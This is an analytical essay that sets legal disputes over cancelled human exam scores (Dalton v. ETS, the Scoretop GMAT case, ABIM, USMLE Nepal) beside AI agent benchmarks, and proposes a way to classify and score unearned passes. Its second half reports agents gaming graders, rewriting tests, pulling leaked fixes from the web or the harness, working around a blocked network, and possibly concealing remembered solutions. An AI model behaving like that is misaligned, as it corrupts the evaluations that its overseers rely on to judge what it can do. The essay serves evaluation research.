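Brian Dalton, a high-school student in New York, took the SAT college admissions test in May 1991 and again in November. His combined score rose from 620 to 1030, according to an appeal ruling in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service*. The New York Court of Appeals' *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995) describes what ETS did next.

ETS reviewed any rise of more than 350 points, so Dalton's rise of 410 points triggered a review. Its security staff compared his two answer sheets, saw a difference in the handwriting and sent them to a document examiner, who concluded that different people had filled them in. A Board of Review then decided provisionally, based on the handwriting, that substantial evidence supported cancelling the November score.

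ETS wrote to Dalton that somebody else might have completed his answer sheet, and gave its reasons. He could send further information, take a free retest, accept cancellation and a refund, ask an institution that received the score to review the matter, or go to arbitration. He could send information and also choose any of the other options, so if his evidence failed to persuade the Board, he could still take the retest or go to arbitration.

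Dalton sent ETS evidence that the November score was his own. He had been ill with mononucleosis in May, and had since taken a preparation course, where his practice results were consistent with his November score. A supervisor and two other students remembered him at the November test, and one of the students hadn't known him before. His family's document examiner concluded that he had written both answer sheets. ETS hired a second examiner, who agreed with its first. It continued to question the score, and Dalton's father sued.

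ETS had not yet finally cancelled the score, and Dalton had turned down both arbitration and a free retest, which would have confirmed the score if the new one came within a set range of it. A retest is not decisive, because chance affects it too. If each score has a standard error of σ, the difference between an honest candidate's two scores has a standard error of √2 × σ. A rule that failed anyone whose score dropped by more than 2σ would therefore fail about 8% of honest candidates, and a higher share of those who had been lucky the first time.

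### The duty to consider a candidate's evidence

The trial court found that ETS had ignored Dalton's evidence and ordered it to release the score. In December 1995, the state's highest court ruled 5–2 that ETS had broken its contract, but required it only to reconsider the score in good faith, not to release it. *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* (Ponessa, 1996) reports that both sides claimed victory.

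ETS's contract with Dalton allowed it to cancel a score if it had "reason to question" its validity, and the judges held that nothing in the contract "compelled ETS to prove that the test-taker cheated". ETS also did not have to investigate Dalton's claims, but because it had invited him to send relevant information, it had to consider what he sent. If it had done so and remained unconvinced, the court would not have interfered unless the decision was arbitrary or irrational.

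ETS argued that only the handwriting was relevant, not Dalton's illness or the people who had seen him at the test. The court replied that ETS had accused Dalton of having someone else take the test for him. Witnesses who saw him there were directly relevant to that accusation, and his illness and practice results offered an innocent explanation for the gap between his scores. ETS's own internal manual gave medical reports and other test results as examples of relevant information.

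Levine dissented in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service*. He argued that ETS had considered the evidence, because it responded by hiring another handwriting expert and sending new samples to the first one. He also thought the Board had reasonably decided that Dalton's presence in the room didn't explain the handwriting. But the new handwriting reports addressed only the report from the family's examiner. They don't show that anyone weighed the illness, the practice results or the witnesses, and several Board members had testified that only a successful retest would validate the score. If that was so, Dalton had very little to gain from the invitation to send evidence.

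The majority would not order ETS to release Dalton's November score, because ETS "certifies to the world" that a candidate has the knowledge and skill to achieve the score it reports. No court had decided whether Dalton took the test himself, and ETS still doubted the score.

### The GMAT and Scoretop

The website Scoretop charged subscribers $30 for 30 days of access to live GMAT questions, which users called "JJs" or "jungle juice". GMAC sued the operators for copyright infringement. In June 2008, it won a default judgment with $2.3 million in damages, and the site closed. GMAC also seized a computer hard drive, and then had to decide what to do about the site's users.

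According to *MBA News Scoretop Scandal Waning*, a post by the admissions consultancy mbaMission, GMAC at first spoke of cancelling thousands of scores, then tacitly accepted that many visitors to Scoretop hadn't known they were doing anything wrong. In an online discussion that July, reposted as *update on gmat cheating scandal* (2008), a GMAC executive limited the investigation to people who had posted questions from their own exams and people who had written on the site that they had seen its questions on theirs.

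GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers Who Used* (2008) reports that GMAC cancelled the scores of 84 people and notified the schools that had received them. Twelve had posted live questions, and GMAC barred them from the exam for at least three years. The other 72 had confirmed seeing questions from the site and could retake the exam. GMAC announced no action against people who had only subscribed, but it reserved the right to act on new information.

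GMAC's treatment of the 72 candidates looks like ordinary invalidation. They had written that they knew some questions in advance, so GMAC had reason to doubt their scores, and it let them earn new ones. The 12 had posted questions after their exams, which can't raise the poster's own score but makes later candidates' scores less trustworthy. Some of the 12 may also have studied other people's questions beforehand, but the ban punished the posting, and to some extent the cancellation probably did too.

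GMAC's rule also depended on what people had written. A subscriber who recognised a dozen questions and said nothing kept their score, though it was as doubtful as the score of someone who thanked the site. The rule therefore penalised candour, much as a ban on remembered solutions would. GMAC may have had no better evidence, but its decision not to cancel the other subscribers' scores didn't show that those scores were valid.

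In a later account, GMAC states that it examined the tests of all subscribers and that most gained little or nothing. The site's collections included very few live questions, and its owner had invented many of the testimonials. If this account is right, some of the 72 scores may have been nearly accurate. GMAC could still reasonably decline to vouch for them, but the case for cancelling them rested on doubt about their accuracy, and GMAC published no estimate of how far off each one was.

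### The doctors' review course

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies American doctors in internal medicine and its specialties. Candidates sign a pledge not to disclose questions. Arora Board Review, a preparation course in New Jersey, encouraged its students to pass on questions from memory right after the exam, and gave them questions from earlier candidates. In June 2010, ABIM sanctioned 139 doctors for sharing or soliciting live questions and sued five doctors whom it called among the "most egregious offenders" (ABIM, 2010). It also removed hundreds of questions from its pool.

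ABIM graded its response by what each person had done, much as GMAC had:

| What the person did | GMAT, 2008 | ABIM, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised the collection and distribution of questions | Lawsuit against the site's operators | Certification revoked |
| Passed on live questions | Score cancelled, ban of at least three years | Certification suspended for up to five years |
| Asked for live questions | No separate rule announced | Certification suspended for up to five years |
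| Confirmed seeing live questions in the exam | Score cancelled, retest allowed | No separate rule announced |
| Only subscribed or attended | No action announced | Letter of concern |

Doctors who had shared or solicited questions but weren't yet certified had to wait at least a year before taking a certification exam. HealthLeaders Media reports that an independent panel appointed by ABIM would hear final appeals. ABIM's evidence included 36 boxes of paper, six hard drives and recordings from the course.

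More than 2,000 doctors received only the letter, according to doctorrw (2013), a physician's blog, and ABIM kept a copy on file. The course had approval for 42 hours of continuing-education credit, which may have reassured some of the doctors. ABIM replied that the operators had repeatedly told students the questions were real. Its president, Christine Cassel, accepted that not everyone had stolen questions but complained that "no one alerted us".

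In its announcement, ABIM addresses conduct and doesn't mention invalidating anyone's exam result. A doctor who took the exam honestly and then emailed the questions to the course could lose certification for years, although the result fairly measured what the doctor knew. Doctors who heard live questions in the course before passing the exam kept their certificates, even though their results were less trustworthy. ABIM treated these doctors most leniently, but it would have had to examine them most closely if it had been deciding only which results to trust.

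Proving what somebody did can also be difficult. ABIM sued another doctor, Jaime Salas Rushford, for copyright infringement over emails to the owner of the course. In January 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ABIM had failed to show that Salas Rushford accessed and copied its 2007 and 2008 exam materials (Bloomberg Law, *Medical Board's Loss Upheld in Test-Question Copyright Appeal*, 2026). The ruling concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle whether ABIM could trust any exam result.

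### The medical licensing scores linked to Nepal

Doctors who want to practise in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). On 31 January 2024, the USMLE programme announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous performance among certain examinees associated with Nepal. It invalidated their scores and required them to take new exams to verify their results, according to the National Resident Matching Program, which matches medical graduates with hospital training posts (NRMP, 2024).

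The decision affected 832 graduates. The Hospitalist reports that 618 of them had one suspect Step score, 202 had two and 12 had three, which comes to 1,058 scores. GMAC and ABIM had relied on messages and other records of what individuals did. The USMLE announcement relied on how people performed, and it didn't distinguish between those who sold questions, those who bought them and those who unknowingly practised on them.

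Latika Giri, a doctor from Kathmandu, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) twelve days later. According to MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal*, Giri claimed that the board had discriminated against Nepali doctors and had broken its own procedures by invalidating scores before examinees could respond or appeal. ETS, by contrast, had written to Dalton before making a final decision.

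On 23 February, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores while the case continued. He put public safety first because doctors were using the scores as credentials to apply for training in American hospitals, and he called the risk "a danger the public should not be forced to shoulder".

Cooper dismissed *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners* on 27 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that he found Giri and a second plaintiff, Swechha Shrestha, had waived their claims by signing release forms and, even without the waiver, had not stated a valid claim of discrimination. Neither ground required him to decide whether either doctor had cheated or whether their scores were accurate.

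### Is invalidation a punishment?

Candidates may find it hard to distinguish invalidation from an accusation, even when the testing organisation says it is accusing nobody. According to MDedge, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Giri case argued that the graduates would lose at least a year of practice whichever option they chose. A court would want proof of what each person had done before imposing such a loss as a punishment. Here the evidence was a statistical pattern, and any method that flags people by their answers will flag some honest ones.

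Looking for anomalies only among candidates from one country is also a problem, because honest candidates from that country are then the only ones who risk a false alarm. A leak among one country's candidates would justify looking there first, but not treating the country itself as evidence against a particular person.

The usual reply is that leaving a doubtful score in place shifts the harm of a possible mistake onto people who had no part in the exam. A hospital uses a licensing score to choose doctors, and its patients have no way to check the choice. Other applicants compete for the same places with scores they earned. Levine described ETS's procedures as an attempt to balance the harm to these people against the harm to the student.

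The balance can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a score is seriously misleading, R the harm from leaving a misleading score in place, and C the harm from withdrawing a sound one. Withdrawing the score does less harm on average when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + R)

If withdrawing a valid score does as much harm as keeping a misleading one, the organisation should withdraw a score only when it is more likely than not to be misleading. If keeping a misleading score does four times as much harm as withdrawing a valid one, a probability above 20% is enough. This helps explain why a medical board might act on weaker evidence than the organisation behind a business-school exam would need.

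The same rule limits what the reply can justify. If a quick, free retest halves the harm to an honest candidate, the threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. If the organisation instead adds a three-year ban that makes the harm ten times as large, the threshold rises to about 71%, ignoring any deterrent effect on others. Evidence strong enough to require a retest can therefore be far too weak to support a ban.

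So the reply justifies withdrawing scores only if the organisation harms honest candidates as little as it can. It has to explain its reasons, consider the candidate's answer and offer a retest soon enough to be useful. An organisation that makes candidates wait a year for a retest leaves them to bear much of the harm from a leak they may have had nothing to do with.

### Losing a score after innocent practice

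When GMAC cancelled the 84 scores, Techdirt's *84 GMAT Scores Cancelled For Students Who Used 'Copyright Infringing' Test Prep* (2008) called it an overreaction, because most test preparation consists of practising on old or sample questions. This is a fair point about blame, since a live question looks just like a retired one and Scoretop had said its own tutors wrote its questions, although many users evidently knew otherwise.

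The candidate in the likelihood-ratio example got 90 of 100 exposed questions right and 60 of 100 secure ones. Suppose this candidate had paid for an ordinary-looking course and believed the provider's claim to have written the questions. The candidate's overall score of 75% is above the exam's 70% pass mark, but the score of 60% on the secure questions is about two standard errors below it. The candidate broke no rule, but the pass is still poor evidence of competence, and it would mislead an employer as badly as if the candidate had bought the questions from a thief.

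The candidate could send the organisation a receipt and the course's advertisement. These would be good evidence against a charge of cheating, but they would also strengthen the case for withdrawing the score by confirming that the candidate had seen the questions. Dalton's illness and practice results, by contrast, suggested that the November score was right. A preparation course that had really improved the student's mathematics would also be a reason to trust the score.

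If a subscriber is innocent, the organisation could rescore the exam on the secure questions or offer a free retest, but it has no grounds for a ban. It should also be careful what it tells others. GMAC's announcement described the people it had investigated as having "paid to receive active test questions", in violation of its policies. A school that read this about an innocent subscriber would take it as a finding of misconduct, even if the only problem was the score.

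## A classification for agent benchmarks

Published schemes for sorting unearned passes mostly describe how a model got the answer or how badly it behaved. An evaluator also needs to know whether the score is still good evidence of the model's capability and who could have prevented the problem. The new classification proposed below treats these four questions separately. Nobody has yet tested it on a large set of runs.

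### What existing schemes separate and miss

Before tool-using agents became common, classifications of contamination could focus on training. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one test example. The training data may contain all or part of the test, and the copies may be reworded, lack the questions or include extra text. The paper excludes "prior task understanding", the skill a model learned from other examples of the same kind of task. Without that exclusion, almost any useful training would count as contamination. But the taxonomy does not cover answers that a model finds during the test.

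CAISI's two categories, which Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination and grader gaming, have the opposite gap because they cover only what happens during a test, not during training. *Glasseek* (2026), which presents a method for training and testing search agents, covers both. It separates internal leakage, where a model learns answers in training, from external leakage, where it retrieves them from the web.

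*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination. A model may have trained on the test item itself, on the documents used to write it, on later reports of the answer, or on so many similar items that it can follow a pattern instead of reasoning. It may also get the answer during the test. These types need different remedies. Keeping a test private, for example, prevents only training on the item itself. This scheme covers more routes to an answer than the other classifications, but it deliberately excludes grader gaming and doesn't record whether the model broke a rule.

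Other researchers sort cases by technique. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) groups techniques into test-set leakage, grader tampering, metric fabrication, answer lookup and offline label distillation. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) merges examples from eleven datasets into six categories, none of which covers memorized solutions. Its "evaluation gaming" category includes both extracting an answer key and modifying tests, although an evaluator would have to fix the first by hiding the key and the second by protecting the tests.

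One could instead classify problems by whether they arose in training or during the test, and by whether they were strategic or accidental. That would separate a developer that trains on test data to raise its score from one that does so by mistake. But evaluators often can't establish intent, and a model's awareness of being tested is a poor proxy for intent. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated less when told in its prompt that it was in a benchmark.

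Researchers disagree most directly about whether a model may use a solution it remembers. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, a study from NVIDIA, count recall as a shortcut if the model acts on it, for example by writing the remembered code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts the same behaviour as honest work, because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. They also disagree about `git log --all`, a command that lists changes on every branch of a project, sometimes including changes made after the version the model is working on. Gui treats it as routine engineering, while Ludwig and colleagues give it as an example of cheating. The two studies could therefore label the same transcript differently.

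Ludwig and colleagues are right about how memory affects the score, and Gui is right about the model's conduct, but a single label can't record both judgments. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has the same problem because its rubric puts suspected training exposure and unintended web searches on one leakage scale from 0 to 3. A low leakage score could mean either that the model may have seen the item before or that it searched the web and found nothing useful.

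Luo and colleagues come closest to separating validity from conduct. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the intended skill, and a violation only if there is also evidence of deliberate exploitation. Of the 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex passed, they found violations in two and other unearned passes in 29. They also trace each violation to the weakness in the benchmark that allowed it. But their labels don't record what the rules were. A pass also counts as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence otherwise, so a model that recalls a solution without saying so would usually get full credit.

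### Four questions about a pass

Before classifying a pass, an evaluator has to state what the score is meant to show. The examples here assume it is meant to show that the model can fix bugs or attack systems that nobody has dealt with before.

The evaluator then asks whether the information revealed the item's solution, a detail of the item, or only general knowledge. Chen and colleagues use four grades of recall: nothing specific, a file or symbol name, the logic of the repair, and part of the patch or its tests. Wang and colleagues similarly grade what search agents find. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. Knowing the right file hardly helps with the username bug, whereas knowing a single function name can decide whether a model passes pylint's `get_annotation` item. A detail should therefore count as part of the solution if the model needed it to pass and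 couldn't have worked it out from the task. Information that would also be available in real use, such as the evidence for a BrowseComp answer, shouldn't count as a leak.

It also matters whether the information came from training, the test environment (including the web) or the harness. If the model exploited the grader instead, it may not have gained any information about the answer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether an action changes the information the model has about the answer or how the scorer treats an answer that is already fixed. Reading a hidden test to find a required function name is solution access, while rewriting the test to accept any name is grader gaming.

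Next, the evaluator checks whether the rules allowed the route, forbade it or didn't address it. Only rules the model could see count. For example, a public ranking may forbid companies from putting solutions in their harnesses, but that rule applies only to the companies if the model never saw it.

A technical block isn't a rule either. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that the video software FFmpeg had received a fix for the bug it was working on. It tried to download the newer code, found the network blocked, searched the project's history for later changes and finally worked out a repair from the code. Gui counts the attempts as cheating but describes a blocked network, not a written ban, so the route was unaddressed. The model may have treated the block as an ordinary fault to work around. Evaluators who want to treat such attempts as disobedience can forbid them in the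 prompt.

Finally, the evaluator asks who could have prevented the pass. There may be several such people, and they are not necessarily to blame. Shao and colleagues argue that a benchmark's validity can't depend on agents ignoring an available shortcut. The designer therefore shares responsibility for not removing the shortcut, even when a model breaks a clear rule by using it.

### Six categories

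These questions sort passes into six categories. If the grader accepted work that doesn't do the task, the pass is grader gaming. If the model did the task using only general knowledge, the pass is ordinary evidence of skill. The other four categories cover passes in which the model used the item's solution, or a detail that served as one. If the solution came from training, the pass is training exposure. If it came from the harness, the pass is a supplied answer. If the model got it from the environment, the pass falls into one category if the rules forbade the route and another if they allowed it or didn't address it.

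| Category | Does the pass show the skill? | Did the model break a rule? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Usually | No | Nobody needs to |
| Training exposure to the item | Doubtful, and no if the pass depended on it | Only if a rule forbade known solutions and the model recognised this one | The developer, and benchmark authors who used public solutions |
| Answer found by an allowed or unaddressed route | No | No | The evaluator |
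| Answer obtained by a forbidden route | No | Yes | The model, and the evaluator who left the route open |
| Answer supplied by the harness | No | Usually not | Whoever built or configured the harness |
| Grader gaming | No | Only if a rule forbade the method | The benchmark's authors, and the model if it broke a rule |

A "no" in the second column means the pass doesn't show that the model has the skill. The model may still have it, and could have passed without the answer. Where the table lists the model as responsible, the run counts against the model's record of following instructions. The developer is also responsible for how it trained the model.

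*ExploitBench* (2026), a test of hacking ability, illustrates general knowledge. Its agents mostly used familiar types of bug and ways of exploiting them, as a human expert would, rather than copying known attacks. *Reveree* (2026) gives a clear example of training exposure. It gave models the descriptions of challenges from picoCTF, a student hacking competition, but not the programs they were supposed to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges. It produced none for challenges from another collection, NYU-CTF, so a general ability to guess flags is unlikely to explain the result.

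The classification splits a category according to the rules only when answers come from the environment. The model could choose to follow a clear ban on using those answers, and the evaluator can often block access to them. A rule against using memorized solutions comes after the model has already learned them. A rule against gaming the grader matters for judging the model's conduct, but a pass without the work is invalid whatever the rules were, so the table records the rule without splitting the category.

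Two cases that are awkward to describe as harness-level or task-level cheating can also be classified by the source of the answer. The solution in the ForgeCode agent's notes came from the web, so it belongs with answers from the environment. The agents that used SlackBench's access token to reach the reference answers also found them in the environment. If no rule addressed this use of the token, most of the responsibility lies with the evaluators who supplied it.

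A model can try several routes in a single run. It might search for a solution, find nothing and then game the grader. The evaluator should classify the run by the route that produced the pass and record the failed search separately as evidence of the model's behaviour.

People may apply the categories differently. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply their five types to published evaluation documents. Agreement about answers acquired during a test was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even after a clarification, ten of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether the type applied at all. People also disagree when reading transcripts. Two researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The proposal's fixed order of questions should help, though this needs testing on real transcripts.

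### Hard cases

In the `edit_only` case, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name from Django's release notes. To the extent that the pass depended on this recall, it counts as training exposure. Few people would expect a model developer to remove a popular library's release notes from its training data, and keeping the benchmark private wouldn't have removed them either. The people who wrote the benchmark are mainly responsible, because its tests required a name that the task left out.

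The patch that Claude Mythos Preview first derived and then recalled belongs under general knowledge if the model's first solution would have passed the hidden tests, and under training exposure if not. The evaluator could recover that solution from the transcript and run the tests on it. This check isn't perfect, since a partial memory could have guided the first solution too. If the transcript doesn't preserve the first solution, the evaluator should record the category as unknown. Angulo and colleagues also allow "unknown" in their disclosure form, so that evaluators don't have to claim certainty they lack.

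Similarity to the reference solution is not enough to show that an agent memorized or copied it. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found 53 passing patches that closely resembled the developers' own repairs. But 47 of them were for six bugs that can be fixed in only a few ways, so independent programmers would probably have written much the same code.

Telling a model not to use known solutions changes what the evaluator can conclude about its conduct, but not where the solution came from. Ludwig and colleagues tested such a ban with three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Their prompt prohibited recalling the project's code from training data, along with other ways of getting the solution, and warned that they would discard any solution that broke the rule. With the network disconnected, the results were:

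| Model | Runs in which memory helped, without and with the ban | Pass rate, without and with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.2% → 6.1% | 71.2% → 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.4% → 4.3% | 75.1% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 33.9% → 8.7% | 76.9% → 79.0% |

The judges detected far less use of memory under the ban, but pass rates hardly changed. The models may have been able to solve most of these tasks without remembering the solution. But the judges identified recall mainly from what the models wrote, so the models may also have kept using their memories without mentioning them. The labels are also uncertain, since people and the judges agreed only 70% of the time about whether an exploit had succeeded in a sample of 100 Qwen runs with neither the ban nor a network connection.

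If a model recalls a solution that the rules ban, the solution should stay in the training-exposure category. Moving it to the forbidden-route category would suggest that the evaluator could have blocked it, as they could block a download. The evaluator should record a broken rule only if the transcript shows that the model recognised the solution and then used it.

Deliberate training on near-copies also counts as training exposure. If a developer rewrites every item in a benchmark and trains a model on the results to raise the model's score, the developer is responsible and the model breaks no rule. Palavalli and colleagues call training directly on test examples the "cheating" condition of their experiment, but with a real benchmark, the developer would be the one cheating.

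Near-copies of test items are harder to distinguish from ordinary practice material. Palavalli and colleagues found that training GPT-2 Large on separate examples of the same task often helped as much as training on the test examples, so a higher score isn't enough to tell which kind of training caused it. Angulo and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to alter the items, for example by changing numbers or names, and reporting scores on both the original and altered versions. If the gain disappears when the correct answer changes, the model had probably learned answers.

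A gain that survives these changes could still come from learning the benchmark's style, as with the models that improved on unseen MuSR puzzles but not on a related test. Under the proposal, those passes would count as general knowledge because no information about a particular item leaked, yet the score would overstate the wider skill. The six categories handle this case poorly because they classify individual passes, and the problem shows up only when an evaluator compares different benchmarks.

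A model may also report that it recognises an item. Ludwig and colleagues quote one that wrote "I've seen this file" before reconstructing code from memory. Such a report breaks no rule and shouldn't count against the model, but it doesn't make the pass valid. It also doesn't prove that the pass depended on memory. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, recalled that FFmpeg had received a fix but still had to work out a repair. The report is a reason to examine the item, and the category depends on what the model did next.

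### How far the comparison with human candidates goes

In human testing, an organisation can withdraw a score without blaming the candidate, as ETS can after a timing error. Likewise, an evaluator can withdraw a model's score on a task if the model remembered the repair, without first deciding whether the model or its developer cheated.

Testing organisations also replace exposed questions. Benchmark authors have been slower to do this, partly because realistic programming tasks are hard to write. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, mainly because their graders were unreliable or agents could get around the test. These changes improved the benchmark, but a repaired task is still exposed if its solution has been public for years. Authors can instead publish a procedure for generating new items, as Angulo and colleagues recommend. That is probably easier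 for arithmetic puzzles than for real software bugs, and models could still learn the pattern behind the items.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to choice. A GMAT candidate decides whether to buy questions from a website, but a model doesn't choose its training data. The developer is in some ways like a coaching school that used live questions, because it selects the material, prepares the model for its tasks and benefits from a high score. The developer is also usually the only party that can search the training data, so an evaluator investigating a suspicious result often has to ask it for evidence.

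The analogy fits some developers better than others. Arora Board Review encouraged doctors to share questions straight after the exam, whereas a developer may collect test items along with other material from the public web. Developers also often run the tests and publish the scores themselves, which is like a coaching school marking its own students' exams. When a testing organisation withdraws a doctor's score, the doctor suffers even if the school was to blame, but withdrawing a model's score mainly affects the developer, who had more control over the exposure than the model did.

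Retesting is also much easier with models than with people. Brian Dalton would have had to sit another exam, and a single new score could have been unusually high or low by chance. An evaluator can run a model many times and average the results. Each run normally starts without any memory of the previous ones, so the model doesn't improve with practice. But repeating an exposed item doesn't help, because a model that remembered the repair once will probably remember it again. A useful retest needs new items, which are still expensive. If wrongly withdrawing a sound score does only a tenth as much harm as leaving a misleading one in place, withdrawal is justified whenever the chance that the score is misleading exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

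The largest difference is how much a model may have read. A testing organisation can usually assume that most candidates haven't seen a question, and look for the few who have. A model may have trained on most of the public web, so an evaluator should start by assuming that it has seen any item whose solution was online before training ended. Limiting how many candidates see a question doesn't help much either, because exposure in an exam affects only some candidates, while a solution that a model has learned is present in every run.

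The statistical tests for item preknowledge also need secure items for comparison, and a fully public benchmark has none. An evaluator can write private items, but testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the items to the developer. Their security then depends partly on the developer not training on them.

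## How to score the affected runs

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. The result therefore depended on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
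|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range of METR's tasks. Only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR caught and on the assumption that Sol would have failed every task it cheated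 on.

A few long tasks can move the result this much because of the shape of METR's fitted curve. If a model passes a share p of tasks of length t, its horizon is

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.6. A model that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 11.5 hours. If cheating raises the pass rate to 80%, the horizon becomes 161 hours, although no task in the set is close to that long.

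The scoring rule mattered much less in METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes when it counted those runs as failures and 3 hours 48 minutes when it counted them as successes. Its conclusions were the same either way.

### Three scores from ten runs

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks once each. It passes four cleanly, passes three by cheating and fails three. The three rules give

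cheating counted as failure: 4 / 10 = 40%

cheating runs discarded: 4 / 7 = 57%

cheating counted as success: 7 / 10 = 70%

To estimate how many tasks the model could have passed honestly, an evaluator needs to know q, the share of the three cheated tasks that it would have passed without cheating:

honest pass rate = (4 + 3q) / 10

Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Discarding the runs sets q to 4/7, which assumes the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others.

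Discarding the runs where a model cheated assumes it would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the rest. That assumption is often wrong, since a model has more reason to cheat on a task it can't solve. If a model solves four of ten tasks, cheats on three and would otherwise have failed those three, its score should be 40%, but discarding them raises it to 57%. In an extreme case, a model could solve one easy task, cheat on the other nine and score 100% after those nine are discarded.

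*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests agents on text games where a program can detect when they hack. It uses this rule for its "hack-free win rate", the chance of winning a game given that the agent didn't hack. It also reports a hack rate, which usefully shows how many games are missing from the win rate, but not whether they were the hard ones.

Counting cheating as failure can be wrong in the other direction, depending on when the model cheats. Suppose it has a 50% chance of solving each task honestly, and cheating always works. One version of the model tries honestly and cheats only if it gets stuck. Another cheats at once. Over many runs, an evaluator would get these scores:

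| Treatment | Cheats only when stuck | Cheats at once |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 0% |
| Discard | 100% | No runs left |
| Count as successes | 100% | 100% |
| Close the loophole and rerun only the cheated tasks | 75% | 50% |
| Close the loophole and rerun everything | 50% | 50% |

Counting cheated runs as failures gives the correct score for the first version, which has already tried and failed, but a badly wrong one for the second. Rerunning only the cheated tasks gives the first version a second attempt that it didn't get on tasks it failed without cheating. Only a full rerun scores both versions correctly.

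Jain's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro suggest that the failure rule can be very harsh. Counting every pass that used a retrieved fix as a failure would cut the score from 87.1% to about 32%, far below the 73.0% the model scored in Jain's restricted rerun.

Discarding those passes instead gives about 71%, but that is probably a coincidence. Some runs retrieved a fix and still failed, and a consistent rule would discard them too. If no run appears in both of Jain's main categories, about 66% of all runs retrieved a fix, and the remaining runs passed about 95% of the time, far above the score in the restricted test.

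In other cases, the failure rule is close to the truth. Luo and colleagues describe a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, in which agents had to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading a finished description of it. The researchers then blocked the network and gave each model three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

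Their SWE-bench Pro results fall in between. Claude Fable 5 passed 36 tasks with a violation. Its successor, Fable 5.1, failed 12 of them but passed between 20 and 24 with no detected violation. The newer model may be more capable, so this is only a rough guide to how many Fable 5 could have passed without a violation.

The failure rule does correctly measure how often the model did the task by acceptable means, which was four times out of ten in the ten-run example. Someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised may care more about that figure than about what the model could have done.

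### Remembered solutions are not failures

When a model fixes Django's username bug from memory, the run doesn't show whether it could have found the repair unaided, so the evidence doesn't support marking the run as a failure. Similarly, when ETS cancels a doubtful exam score, it doesn't give the candidate a zero.

Suppose two models can each fix 75% of new bugs, and a benchmark has 100 items of similar difficulty. The first model has memorized 20 of the solutions, so it passes those 20 and 60 of the other 80, for a score of 80%. The second has memorized none and scores 75%. Marking the first model's memorized passes as failures would lower its score to 60%, and it would look much weaker than the second model even though the two are equally capable.

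Removing the 20 items for both models gives each 75%. Removing them only for the first model could make the comparison unfair, because the models would be taking different tests. If the memorized items were harder than the rest, the first model's test would be easier. Anthropic avoided this in its Mythos Preview analysis by removing flagged items for every model.

This example assumes that the evaluator knows which items the model memorized. Usually the evaluator only suspects certain items, and removing too few leaves the score partly inflated.

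### Matching the remedy to the problem

The remedy depends on how the model got its pass:

| Problem | Preferred remedy | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized solution | Replace the exposed items | Remove them for every model compared |
| Solution found on the web or the test machine | Close the route and rerun | Report a range |
| Solution supplied by the harness | Rerun with a clean harness | Withhold the result |
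| Grader gaming | Repair the grader and rerun | Count the runs as failures |

Scoring an affected run as a failure is easiest to defend when the model gamed the grader, because it didn't do the task. But the model might have been able to do it, so a rerun is a better way to measure capability.

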